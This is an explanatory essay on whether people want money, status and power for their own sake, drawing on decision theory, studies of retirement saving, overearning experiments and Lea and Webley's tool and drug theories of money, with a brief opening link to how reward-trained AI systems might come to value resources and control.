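# Human intrinsic desires for money, status, knowledge and power

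## What it means to want something for its own sake

People want money, status, knowledge and power, mostly for obvious reasons. Money buys things. Status, meaning the respect, admiration and voluntary deference of others, brings allies and better treatment. Knowledge improves decisions, and power lets a person decide matters that others would otherwise decide. Yet many people keep wanting all four even when having more does them no further good. Perhaps natural selection built in these desires because the things desired helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Or perhaps each person learned the desires because the things kept leading to other rewards. Which explanation is right also matters somewhat for artificial intelligence, since developers train many AI systems by reward, and resources, information and control would help such a system with almost any task.

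An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A retired bookkeeper, aged eighty-four, has £600,000 in the bank. Her pension covers more than she spends. She has no plans for the money and nobody in mind to inherit it, and she will die without spending any of it. She still moves £500 into savings on the first of every month, and last year she changed banks for a slightly better rate.

For most of her working life the money had *instrumental value*, which is the worth a thing has because it helps to get something else: in her case food, heating and the rent. If she now has an *intrinsic desire* for money, she wants it for its own sake, so that the wanting remains where the money brings no further benefit. (Writers on AI usually say "terminal" where philosophers say "intrinsic", and mean much the same.)

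A person can want something both for its own sake and for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) defines a desire as intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, the bookkeeper's desire for savings can be intrinsic even if the savings are useful to her, as long as their uses don't fully account for why she wants them.

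The same entry describes what philosophers call a realizer desire, which is easy to mistake for a desire for a means to an end. Suppose someone wants to be civil, and so keeps quiet when a drunk wakes him at night. Keeping quiet is itself the civil behaviour, not a means of producing civility. The bookkeeper may be in a similar position if she really wants to be a thrifty person. The growing balance is then part of her thrift, and she intrinsically desires thrift rather than money.

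Psychological hedonism is the old view that people want only pleasure for its own sake. On that view, the bookkeeper wants the pleasure of reading her bank statement, and the money is a means to it. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the statement pleases her when she expects no further benefit from the money. This section therefore doesn't count the pleasure of simply having a thing as a "further benefit".

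Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) puts the distinction in a form exact enough to calculate with. An ideal decision-maker has a list of actions and a list of possible outcomes. A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and P(O | A) is the probability of outcome O after action A. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

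where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3, so giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin appears nowhere in U. All of its worth comes from the probabilities, and if the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that worth would vanish at once.

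Suppose the bookkeeper's U contains only a comfortable old age, worth 1, and she is 98 per cent sure of one whether she keeps the next £500 or lets it go. Both actions score 0.98, so she ought to be indifferent. If she prefers to keep the money, she may think it slightly improves her chances (0.981 against 0.980, say), in which case it has instrumental value. Or U may also contain the balance itself, in which case she wants the money for its own sake.

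A real person could also be doing neither, because nobody does the full calculation. Yudkowsky describes instrumental values as shortcuts. If some state B usually leads to C, a planner saves effort by aiming at B without recalculating every time. A good planner drops the shortcut when B stops leading to C. The bookkeeper may have kept using a shortcut that no longer works.

### Two timescales

Both explanations of her saving start from usefulness. They differ over when the money, or something like it, was useful, and to whom.

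A vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The *reward function* is the rule that says which outcomes count as good for the learner. *Learned value* is the learner's own estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an object. For a human baby, milk plausibly counts as good from the outset, by an inherited rule, while the footsteps of the person who brings it gain value only after enough feeds. (Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for this, corrects each estimate in the light of the next one.)

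*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) places reward functions and learned values on separate timescales. Over generations, selection fixes a reward function that serves animals well across the range of environments they might be born into. Within one lifetime, an animal learns values that fit its own environment. Every animal of a species may need water, so a taste for drinking can be inherited, but each animal has to learn where to find water, which varies between environments.

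If natural selection explains the bookkeeper's saving, she has a *built-in desire*, one whose reward is fixed by inherited biology. Bank balances are much too recent for selection to have favoured a desire for them specifically, so the reward would have to come from something older, such as having a store to draw on. If learning explains her saving, she has a *learned desire*. Sixty years of using money to get food and warmth have raised its learned value, which has stayed high.

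Neither explanation requires her to be thinking about usefulness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues make this point about curiosity in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Exploring clearly helps animals survive, but psychologists disagreed about why an animal explores. The question was whether exploring had brought it rewards earlier in its own life or evolution had built in the motive.

A learned desire can be intrinsic, although Singh and colleagues reserve the term "intrinsic reward" for rewards that are hard-wired from the start of life. Plenty of people want a particular ice hockey team to win for no further reason, and nobody is born with that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder about how such desires might form. A small child wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before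 both. In time the child wants her there for her own sake, whether or not it ever noticed the connection. What the bookkeeper wants her money for today and how she came to want it are therefore separate questions that need different evidence.

### Three tests, and what else could explain a pass

The *sacrifice test* is whether a person will give up something, such as food or comfort, to get a thing that cannot help them. Almost anybody will accept useless money or news for free, but someone who makes a sacrifice to get it really wants it. Singh and colleagues cite rats that endured the pain of crossing an electrified grid to explore unfamiliar spaces, and hungry rats that under certain conditions would rather explore than eat.

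It is hard to show that something "cannot help" because the future is uncertain, and something with no use today may be insurance. For all the rats knew, there was better food or a way out on the far side of the grid. The bookkeeper might live to a hundred and spend her last ten years in a nursing home at £60,000 a year, which would use up all her money. If she saves because she fears this, her saving is ordinary prudence and is not evidence of an intrinsic desire. An experimenter can rule out insurance as a motive by offering things that can have no later use, such as tokens that become worthless when the session ends or news that arrives after the last decision.

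The remaining possibility is that people miscalculate, because they misread rules or overrate small chances. Someone who pays for a useless thing because they think it is useful has only an instrumental desire and a false belief. Experimenters can help rule this out by checking that participants understand the set-up and by letting them play many rounds, since errors should shrink with feedback.

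It is harder to rule out that a person wants something for a hidden use. A large bank balance may impress relatives or a bank manager, and asking a lot of questions may make a person look clever. Experiments can remove most of these uses by making choices anonymous, though participants can still try to impress the experimenter or themselves.

The *removal test* for an intrinsic desire is whether the desire persists after it stops being useful. In Yudkowsky's everyday example, a man puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out again when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the general rule that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only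 as long as they are useful. A desire that outlives its use is therefore either intrinsic or a sign that the mind is not functioning well in that sense.

Habit is the obvious example of the second possibility. The bookkeeper has made her transfer on the first of the month for decades and may do it with no more desire than another person has when locking the front door. Philosophers face the same problem when they try to define desire. If a desire for something were just a tendency to bring it about, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. A common solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to say that someone who desires a thing tends to do *whatever she believes* will bring it about. One way to test for habit, then, is to block the usual route. Habit would be a poor explanation if the bank abolished standing orders and the bookkeeper walked to the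 branch in the rain to make her deposit, and her change of bank last year already counts against it.

A learned value may take many disappointments to fade, so still wanting something an hour after it stops being useful is weak evidence of wanting it for its own sake. In animal experiments, a signal that has become rewarding only because it predicts food stops being rewarding unless food still follows it at least occasionally. According to Singh and colleagues, the chance to explore stays rewarding without any such renewal. This is better evidence than the electrified grid, because an animal that explored only in hope of food should eventually have given up.

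The *early-appearance test* concerns a desire's origin. If people want something before they have had any chance to learn its use, that suggests the desire is built in. Singh and colleagues note that children explore spontaneously very soon after birth, when they have had little opportunity to connect exploring with food or comfort, and they conclude from the evidence as a whole that evolution built in the motive to explore.

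A desire that appears early in life may still have a use that the observer has missed. Infants learn quickly, and a baby who reaches for a new object may already have found that reaching gets them smiled at and picked up. Ruling this out requires testing very early, or raising animals so that getting what they want never leads to anything else good, which no one can do with children. A desire's absence in infancy is also less informative than its presence. Sexual desire, for example, arrives more than a decade after birth, and hardly anyone concludes that people learn it from scratch. The test can't show a desire for money itself, because newborns don't use money. At most, it could show an early liking for something broader, such as keeping hold of things.

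### Whether minds keep means and ends apart

All three tests depend on a distinction between means and ends that may be faint in human minds. Yudkowsky draws it sharply for his ideal decision-maker but doubts that the brain does. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, although most people who hold the first hold it because of the second. People cannot list everything they value and why, and probably do not even store the history of those values. They can ask themselves whether they would still want one thing if another were different, which Yudkowsky thinks often works but has many pitfalls. The three tests use behaviour to answer much the same question, so they at least do not depend on self-knowledge.

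Some psychologists no longer draw a sharp line between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) define intrinsic motivation as the degree to which a person experiences an activity and its goal as fused. They expect several conditions to increase fusion, including repeated pairing of the two, a goal that only this activity serves, a resemblance between them, and a short delay. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley apply the same idea to jobs, where people who feel that the work is its own end are more interested in it and enjoy it more. The bookkeeper would be a good candidate for fusion because she has paired saving with safety for sixty years, and for much of that time her savings were perhaps all that kept her from homelessness.

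A more radical suggestion, which has come up in discussions of AI goals, is that values may not divide into means and ends any more than genes do. Plants rarely change the genes for chlorophyll because those genes came early and others came to rely on them, so replacing them would now break too much. No gene exists as an end. Still, calling the chlorophyll genes ends and the others means of passing them on would make correct predictions, since later genes tend to evolve in ways that help the chlorophyll genes along. Values might grow in the same way. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for meeting them, and those strategies become fixed and acquire strategies of their own. On this picture, it makes more sense to ask how much of the bookkeeper's life now depends on her saving, and how hard it would be to replace, than to ask whether it is a means or an end.

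The picture is probably partly right about how desires become established, but as a complete account it predicts too much. Many people do a job for forty years, arrange their lives around its wages, and give it up without regret when they retire. Others love something the first time they try it, before anything else in their lives could depend on it. The two kinds of wanting also still respond differently to changes in belief. A man who eats spinach only for his health will stop if he learns that it does him no good, while a man who likes the taste will carry on.

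If a means can be fused with its end to different degrees, the line between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake is blurred. The tests are still useful, but they measure how much someone wants the thing for its own sake, rather than whether they do. The bookkeeper, for example, might queue for an afternoon to keep £500 that she could never use, but not for a week.

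## Earning and saving more than one will ever use

Plenty of real people save much as the bookkeeper does. In the life-cycle model, economists' standard account of saving, people build up wealth while they work so that they can spend it once they retire. Someone with no other motive would aim to die with nothing left. In practice retired households spend their wealth very slowly, especially those who earned the most, and many die leaving large estates. French, Jones and McGee (2022) call this the "retirement savings puzzle". Retired single people do tend to draw their savings down as they age, but the savings of retired couples tend to rise, according to De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?*

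Saving is hardest to explain among the very rich. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared four surveys of American household wealth between 1983 and 1995 with a life-cycle model that allowed for uncertainty about the future. The model predicted that even rich people would be spending down their wealth at a fair pace by age eighty, but in the surveys the wealth of the richest 1 per cent levelled off at about sixty-five and didn't noticeably fall after that. The richest households had also built up far more wealth during their working lives, relative to their incomes, than the model predicted, even when Carroll assumed that savers were unusually patient.

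The very rich may save so much partly because very large fortunes are hard to spend. When Carroll was writing, the press put Bill Gates's wealth at $40 billion. At a return of 10 per cent a year, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop his fortune from growing. Buying paintings, estates or a sports team wouldn't have helped much, because he would still have owned them as assets. Someone that rich needs little motive to leave most of a fortune unspent, but it is harder to see why they would keep working to add to it.

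### Putting wealth into the utility function

Carroll's proposal is that unspent wealth is itself worth something to its owner. A person chooses how much to spend over a lifetime, c, and how much to leave unspent, w, so as to make

u(c) + v(w)

as large as possible. Each extra pound adds less than the one before, whether the person spends it or keeps it, but the value of extra spending falls away faster. In the version that Carroll solves exactly, u(c) = −1/c and v(w) = ln(1 + w). (The minus sign is harmless, since more spending brings −1/c closer to zero.) An extra unit of spending is then worth about 1/c², and an extra unit of wealth about 1/(1 + w). The best plan is to spend until the two are equal, or to spend everything if they never are. For someone with total resources W this gives

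c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(1 + W))) / 2

or c = W, if that is smaller.

Suppose that one unit is £500,000 and that three people with identical tastes have very different amounts to dispose of over their lives.

| | Total resources | Spends | Leaves unspent | Share unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | £0.5 million | £0.5 million | nothing | 0% |
| Dentist | £2.5 million | £1 million | £1.5 million | 60% |
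| Factory owner | £54.5 million | £5 million | £49.5 million | 91% |

The factory owner has nearly twenty-two times as much as the dentist but spends only five times as much. If she spent 40 per cent of her money, as the dentist does, that would be almost £22 million, and another pound saved would then be worth nearly thirty times as much to her as another pound spent. The shop assistant likes wealth as much as she does, but he saves nothing because every pound is worth more to him spent than saved.

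The rich therefore don't have to be especially greedy for the model to work. Even a mild liking for wealth will eventually outweigh the pleasure of spending if it fades more slowly.

Carroll quotes the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that utility theory is circular, since one can explain any behaviour by adding a taste for it. A related model in *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* includes the life-cycle and bequest models as special cases, so it must fit the data at least as well as they do. Carroll accepts that a new term in the utility function needs evidence beyond the facts it was meant to fit, and he looks for that evidence in what rich people have said about themselves.

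Rich people have given different reasons for accumulating more than they will ever spend. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". Cornelius Vanderbilt objected to giving away his surplus because he would be giving away control along with it. Others have said that they were building a fortune to do good with it, and some of them later founded universities and museums. Carroll argues that all of these motives lead to the same saving behaviour as a love of wealth for its own sake, so an economist who only wants to predict saving can represent any of them with v(w), the utility of holding wealth.

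The differences do matter, though, to the question of what people want for its own sake. If Vanderbilt kept his money because he wanted control, the money had instrumental value, and control may have been what he intrinsically desired. If Hunt was keeping score, he may have wanted rank or the satisfaction of doing something well. The term v(w) represents the value of unspent wealth to its owner, but it doesn't specify why the owner values it.

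### Medical bills and long lives

Ordinary prudence, rather than a taste for wealth, may explain some of this saving. Old people don't know how long they will live or what their care will cost. In *Why do the Elderly Save?*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2009) estimated how both risks affect saving among retired single Americans.

Average out-of-pocket medical bills rose steeply with age, from $1,100 a year at seventy-five to $9,200 at ninety-five. They also rose with income. A ninety-five-year-old in the poorest fifth could expect to pay $1,700 a year and one in the richest fifth $15,800, because public insurance covers most of poor people's costs while richer people pay for better care themselves. Between the ages of seventy-four and eighty-four, the median assets of the richest fifth fell from $170,000 to $130,000. When the economists removed medical bills from their model, the same people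 ran their assets down to $60,000. So on this estimate, over half of what they still had at eighty-four was there because of medical costs.

De Nardi and her co-authors built a second version of the model in which people choose how much medical care to buy, so a rich person could buy less of it. Medical costs still had a large effect on saving.

Their results also weaken part of Carroll's case. He took his life-cycle model largely from Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, who estimated the medical costs of a hundred-year-old at about 16 per cent of the average that De Nardi and colleagues found in better data. Savers facing such small bills would have less reason to hold on to their money. Comparing people of different ages can also mislead, because rich people live longer. Those who survive to ninety were richer than average to begin with, so they can look thriftier than they are. Ignoring this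 would understate by more than half the rate at which seventy-four-year-olds in the sample spend down their assets. Carroll's age comparison probably has some of the same bias.

But medical bills can't plausibly explain the largest fortunes. Median assets in De Nardi's sample never went above $200,000, even in the top fifth. At 3 per cent interest, a person with $50 million earns $15,800 in about four days. Some people need care that costs many times the average, but hardly anyone needs tens of millions of dollars' worth.

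Annuities seem to offer a way to separate prudence from other motives for saving. The buyer gives an insurer a lump sum and receives an income until death. This should appeal to someone who saves only out of fear of outliving their money, since it removes that fear and leaves nothing unspent at death. Carroll counted state pensions and home values as annuities, and found that the average household over sixty-five held about 55 per cent of its wealth in this form, compared with 10 per cent among the richest 1 per cent.

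This is weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect to live a long time are the keenest to buy annuities, so insurers have to charge more, and the price may put off everybody else. An annuity also can't produce a large sum at short notice for an operation or a nursing home. Carroll makes both points himself. And the 55 per cent isn't much evidence that ordinary people like annuities, because nobody chooses whether to have a state pension and most people buy a house to live in. The figures do show that the rich keep most of their wealth in a form that will outlast them. They might do so to provide for an heir, to cover a hospital bill or for the pleasure of owning it.

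### Saving for heirs

If people save for their children, then people without children should save less and spend more in old age. Carroll looked at wealthy elderly people in the 1992 and 1995 surveys. Of those with children, 5 per cent said their spending usually exceeded their income, and 23 per cent said it had done so in the past year. Essentially none of those without children said either. In tax records of large estates from 1982, childless people left almost exactly as much on average as parents did.

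Few of the rich said they were saving for their heirs, either. In the 1992 survey, 2 per cent of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason for saving, and only 4 per cent put it among their top five. None of the eight wealthy people in a three-hour discussion of saving mentioned it.

All this counts against children as the main motive for saving, but it doesn't show that people save because they love money. Only about one in ten elderly couples is childless, so the surveys included too few rich childless couples for Carroll to trace how their wealth changed with age. Childless people may want to leave money to nieces, nephews or a favourite charity. They also have more reason to save for paid care, because they have no children to look after them. Parents' recorded spending may include gifts to their children, which would make parents look less thrifty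 than they are. The tax records cover only people who died rich, so they leave out any childless people who spent their whole fortunes on themselves.

More recent work suggests that leaving money to heirs is a more important motive. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) studied retired couples and single people and found that most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but that couples and richer households, who own most of the wealth, save more for bequests. The survey answers may differ because rich people don't like to admit that they are saving for their children, or because their motives have changed since 1992.

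A more interesting possibility is that "bequest motive" is too narrow a name for what such models measure. In the 2009 model, a person gets satisfaction from an estate of size e according to the formula

θ(e + k)^(1−ν) / (1 − ν)

where θ sets the strength of the motive, ν sets how fast extra wealth loses its appeal, and k sets how rich someone must be before the motive has any effect. This is nearly the same formula as Carroll's v(w) in its general form. It contains no heir. A man who simply couldn't bear to part with his money would leave a large estate, and an economist fitting the formula to his assets could conclude that he had a strong bequest motive. Data on how much people own at each age can show that prudence isn't the whole story for the rich, but they can't easily tell a devoted father from a miser.

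### Chocolates left on the table

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) ruled out heirs and future bills as reasons to earn by having people earn something they could neither keep nor pass on.

Bownds (2013), in a blog post also titled *Overearning*, reprints the researchers' description of the procedure. Each participant sits at a computer with a headset for two five-minute periods. In the first period, the participant can relax and listen to music or press a key that interrupts it with a noise. The noise stands for work, and enough presses earn a chocolate. In the second period, the participant can eat the chocolates but can't earn more, and must leave any uneaten ones on the table. Participants can't eat any chocolates before then. The experimenters explained all of this in advance and told participants that their only aim was to make themselves as happy as possible during the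 experiment.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants could listen to piano music from a video game or earn chocolates by listening to a noise like somebody sawing wood. Those who earned a chocolate for every 20 noises earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3, leaving about 60 per cent behind. Those who needed 120 noises for each chocolate earned 2.5 on average.

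To see whether 4.3 chocolates were too few, the researchers described the experiment to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The group said about four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

Anyone aiming for four chocolates needed to listen to 80 noises at the high rate and 480 at the low rate (if that many were possible in five minutes). Judging by the averages, the high earners listened to roughly 214 noises and the low earners to 300. So the two groups did much more similar amounts of work than if they had been aiming for a set number of chocolates.

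"Overearning" calls this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired instead of stopping when they have enough. On this reading, the participants kept earning chocolates because they never considered how many they wanted, not because they especially loved chocolate.

Two further experiments support that reading. In one, participants earned jokes that were then shown on a screen over a fixed three minutes. If they earned too many, each joke disappeared before they could enjoy it, and the best number to earn was about 6.6. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3, while those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier afterwards. If people had wanted a large number of jokes for its own sake, asking them how many they wanted should have made little difference.

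In the other experiment, participants had to listen to the noise only 10 times to earn each chocolate. When they reached 12 chocolates, some read on the computer that they had hit a limit, and the others read that they could go on earning. Those with the limit mostly stopped listening to the noise, although they were free to continue, so they can't have enjoyed the work very much. They also rated themselves happier than those who could go on earning. Someone who wanted more chocolates for their own sake should have found the limit frustrating.

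The original result has other possible explanations. Participants couldn't be sure how hungry they would feel, so it was reasonable to earn a few spare chocolates, though six or so seems like a lot. The screen showed a running count, which may have turned earning into a game with a score. Pressing a key was also the only thing to do in the room, and some people may have thought the experimenter wanted them to do it. Participants also had no chance to learn from a first attempt, and people who had just left six chocolates uneaten might well earn fewer the next time.

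All of these experiments come from one team, so independent replications would be valuable. Hsee doesn't claim that the results apply directly to life outside the laboratory, and told Chicago Booth Review that he hoped other researchers would run field studies. Continuing to earn money is also much less obviously a mistake than continuing to earn chocolates, because a person can eat only so many chocolates in five minutes, while leftover money stays useful for years.

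The experiments complicate the sacrifice test from the previous section. The participants appeared to meet it, since they gave up pleasant music and put up with an unpleasant noise to get chocolates that were no use to them. But the best explanation seems to be that they carried on without thinking. A sacrifice shows an intrinsic desire only if people would still make it after a simple prompt to think about what the reward is for.

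Some rich people would pass this stricter version. According to a historian whom Carroll quotes, both Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson promised themselves they would retire once they reached a certain level of wealth, and both carried on after reaching it. Thinking about how much was enough stopped the people earning jokes, but it didn't stop these two men, so something else must have kept them going. In Carnegie's case it probably wasn't a love of keeping money, since he gave away over 90 per cent of his fortune before he died.

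### Misers and hoarders

A miser seems like a better example than Carroll's rich households of someone who wants money for its own sake. Those households give up very little by saving, because they can already buy nearly anything they like, while a miser sits in a cold house to save on heating he could easily afford.

Psychiatrists have no separate diagnosis for this. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists miserliness as one of eight signs of obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, a long-standing pattern of perfectionism and excessive control. A diagnosis requires at least four of the eight, so a person can be a miser without having the disorder, or have it while spending freely. The manual describes a miser as someone who spends as little as possible on himself and others because he sees money as something to store up against future catastrophes. If that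 is his reason, he would pass the removal test only if he kept saving after he stopped being afraid.

People with hoarding disorder, which became a separate diagnosis in DSM-5 in 2013, have lasting difficulty parting with objects, whatever their value, because they feel a need to keep them and find letting them go distressing. The objects pile up until they clutter the rooms people live in, unless someone else clears them away. The diagnosis also requires that the problem cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life, and that no other medical or mental condition explain it better. Most estimates suggest that between 2 and 6 per cent of people have the disorder.

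Miserliness resembles hoarding disorder only superficially. A diagnosis of hoarding disorder requires difficulty discarding possessions, but it doesn't require a desire for more of them. People with the disorder often feel attached to particular objects or responsible for not wasting them, whereas money is interchangeable and people don't throw it away. A large bank balance also doesn't clutter a home, so the clutter criterion would exclude almost everyone who hoards money. Many people with hoarding disorder also buy far more than they can use, which uses up money they could have saved.

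## How money comes to attract people: the tool and drug theories

Money is an odd thing for people to desire. Hunger and sexual desire, which other animals share, steer people towards things that help them survive and reproduce. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built in a desire for it, and people who grow up without it soon take to it when they move somewhere that uses it. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, Lea and Webley (2006) tried to explain how something so new could become such a strong motive.

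Adrian Furnham, another psychologist, objected that pay does little to motivate people at work. In reply, Lea and Webley cited a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds, or about 75 with strong urging and in some cases hypnosis. When the experimenter offered them $5 (about $30 in 2006 money) to beat their records, they lasted 110 seconds on average. Money can evidently motivate people strongly, though the patients may have been thinking only of what they would buy with it.

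### New means and false rewards

According to the tool theory, people want money only for what it gets them. People buy newspapers because they are a new way of getting information, which has always been useful to animals, so there is no need to suppose an instinct for newspapers. Money would likewise be a new way of getting things people already want, such as food, shelter, security or the admiration of their neighbours.

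The drug theory starts from things that people and animals want even though those things bring none of the benefits for which the desire evolved. For example, saccharin tastes sweet but contains no sugar, and herring gull chicks beg for food from a striped knitting needle. Lea and Webley extend the idea to things that act through thought rather than the senses, such as a novel that makes readers cry over people who never existed. They think money is a drug of this kind, which sets off responses that evolved for some older reward, and that part of its appeal comes from those responses rather than from what it buys.

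If the tool theory fully explains money's appeal, people value money only for what it gets them. According to the drug theory, people also want money for its own sake, but that desire could be either built in or learned. For example, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that money becomes rewarding because it keeps coming before other rewards, and Lea and Webley count this as a drug theory. So evidence against the tool theory isn't necessarily evidence for a built-in desire.

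### What the tool theory struggles to explain

Lea and Webley argue that a pure tool theory can't account for several findings:

- Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. British people remembered coins as larger under their old names than under their decimal names, although the coins were identical. By then a decade of inflation had cut what the decimal coins would buy.
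- People respond partly to the number on a payslip or price tag rather than to what the money will buy. Economists call this "money illusion". A 5 per cent pay rise can feel like a gain when prices have gone up by 8 per cent.
- People often resist new coins and notes, and some hang on to old currency that no shop will take.
- Cash is often an unacceptable present. Young British adults thought it wrong to give money to their mothers. A book token often causes less offence, although it buys only books.
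- In questionnaires, people's feelings about money vary almost independently of how carefully they budget.
- In one brain-imaging study, the prospect of immediate money activated areas that respond to immediate rewards. The payment was in tokens for an online bookshop, so participants would have to wait days for anything they bought.

Most of these findings show that money is psychologically unusual, not that people want it for its own sake. A mother who would be embarrassed by a £20 note from her son doesn't have an especially strong desire for money. Money illusion may be a simple mistake, since people can read a price at a glance but have to work out the effect of inflation. Lea and Webley themselves accept that a purely practical analysis can explain why Americans rejected a new dollar coin.

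The old currency in the drawer is more relevant, because it seems to pass the removal test. But the evidence for it is anecdotal, and some cases point the other way. A 1923 photograph reproduced in one of the published commentaries shows a German woman using worthless banknotes as kindling. Lea and Webley point out that people in countries with high inflation lose interest in the local currency but still want dollars, so their interest in money as such survives. But the tool theory also predicts that they would want dollars, because dollars still buy things.

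### Trading and playing

A drug theory is not much use unless it specifies which older rewards money imitates. Lea and Webley propose two, exchange and object play.

The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping unrelated individuals if they are likely to return the favour. Humans are well suited to this because they live long lives in stable groups and can remember who owes them what. Returning favours is close to trade. If our ancestors gained from exchange for long enough, selection may have made it enjoyable in itself, and money may now produce some of that enjoyment even when there is nothing worth trading. But it is uncertain when trade began. Some writers think it is as old as our species, while most anthropologists have placed it much later.

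This proposal explains why cash makes an awkward present. Close relatives help one another without keeping track of who owes what, so paying a relative treats them as a trading partner and implies that the relationship has become less close.

Object play is the liking that people, especially children, have for small things they can hold and carry around, and coins suit it well. Children also swap toys in the playground, so they may learn to enjoy exchange and handling objects at the same time. Lea and Webley predict that people will manage money less well when it exists only as a figure in an account, and they cite stories of people who overspend with each new kind of card. A simpler explanation for those stories is that spending is harder to notice when no cash leaves the wallet.

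Neither motive fits the bookkeeper well. She isn't exchanging her savings for anything, and she can't hold them in her hand. Siegfried Dewitte similarly argued in his commentary that money someone keeps is withdrawn from exchange. He suggested that people value it because it frees them from depending on others. Two other commentators, David Booth and Paul Bouissac, proposed an instinct for hoarding. Many animals store food, and laboratory rats even hoard blocks of wood.

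Lea and Webley replied that most people save less than they intend to, and that misers are unusual. This is a fair reply if we want to explain why almost everyone likes getting paid. But people who accumulate more than they could ever use are unusual too, and hoarding seems to be a better explanation for their behavior.

### Ordinary learning as a rival

Three of the commentaries argued that conditioning could explain money's appeal without any special instincts. Money comes before so many different rewards that it could become attractive whatever a person needs at the time. Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace added that learning to avoid something unpleasant is especially persistent. Dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock keep jumping long after the shocks have stopped. Someone who saves for fear of poverty may be in the same position, because as long as she never becomes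 poor, she never finds out whether she needed the money.

In their reply, Lea and Webley accept that a signal for food can become rewarding. However, in nearly all the animal experiments, including those that train apes to work for tokens, the signal or token is linked to only one kind of reward and loses its appeal when the animal no longer wants that reward. Researchers have found it very difficult to link a token to more than one reward. Token schemes work on people, but those people already understood money. So nobody had shown that conditioning alone can produce a desire that doesn't depend on any particular need.

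The reply shows that the conditioning theory is unproven, but the trading instinct is at least as speculative. Lea and Webley expected some region of the brain to respond specifically to opportunities for trade. Don Ross and David Spurrett pointed out that the research they cited had found no such region. It had found that brains learn to predict the value of rewards in many settings, which is roughly what a conditioning theorist would expect.

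### Food, air miles and rational attachment

The drug theory also depends on a contrast between money and rewards that serve their evolved function, such as food. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe argued that food doesn't provide this contrast. After people miss a meal or two, the brain activity that accompanies their craving resembles that of drug addicts waiting for a dose. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy supply, becomes more active only after a fast of about 36 hours. People with plenty of food may therefore eat largely out of something like addiction. Ascoli and McCabe suggested that food and opportunities to trade were both scarce for our ancestors, so natural selection didn't favor an upper limit on the desire for either.

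Lea and Webley welcomed this as an extension of their theory, although it makes the word "drug" less informative. If eating a second dinner is drug-like, so are many other things people do. Ross and Spurrett made this objection, pointing out that most human sex has nothing to do with reproduction. The reply was that "tool" and "drug" are broad classes of theory, and that evidence could refute only a claim about which older motives money draws on.

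Kemp and Grace tested the broader idea with air miles, which they call "near-money". Air miles have accounts and balances as money does, but they buy far fewer things, so they should keep much of money's drug-like appeal and little of its usefulness. If so, people should overvalue them. In Britain, people were willing to pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the median offer was NZ$50 for 1,000 points, which bought about NZ$12.50 of cheap air travel.

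Lea and Webley took these results as support for the theory, which deserves credit for making a prediction that could have failed. But the results have more ordinary explanations. Few people know what an air mile is worth, so they may have offered too much because they guessed wrong, not because they desired the miles themselves. Ignorance doesn't easily explain why members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members, but members can also use extra points to reach a free flight. A better test would be to tell people the cash value first and see whether they still overpay.

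The philosopher Adrian Walsh objected that the two theories leave no room for attitudes to money that are neither practical nor irrational. Someone might refuse to sell a thing at any price because selling it would betray what it means to them, and most people wouldn't call that a malfunction. He is right that a desire can lack an evolutionary function without being irrational. The pleasure of reading fiction is drug-like by Lea and Webley's own definition, but it isn't foolish to read novels. The bookkeeper could likewise enjoy her balance for its own sake without making a mistake. It would be a mistake only if she thought she was going to need the money, or if she gave up things she cared about more.

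### Money in the brain scanner

Since 2006, researchers have pooled brain-imaging studies to compare money with other rewards. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (Sescousse et al., 2013) combined 87 studies of people receiving money, food or erotic pictures. All three rewards activated a shared network that included the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is heavily involved in reward. But money produced more activity at the very front of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while food and erotic pictures produced more in the anterior insula. A later analysis of 190 studies, reported by Neuroscience News, also found both shared and distinct regions for the three rewards.

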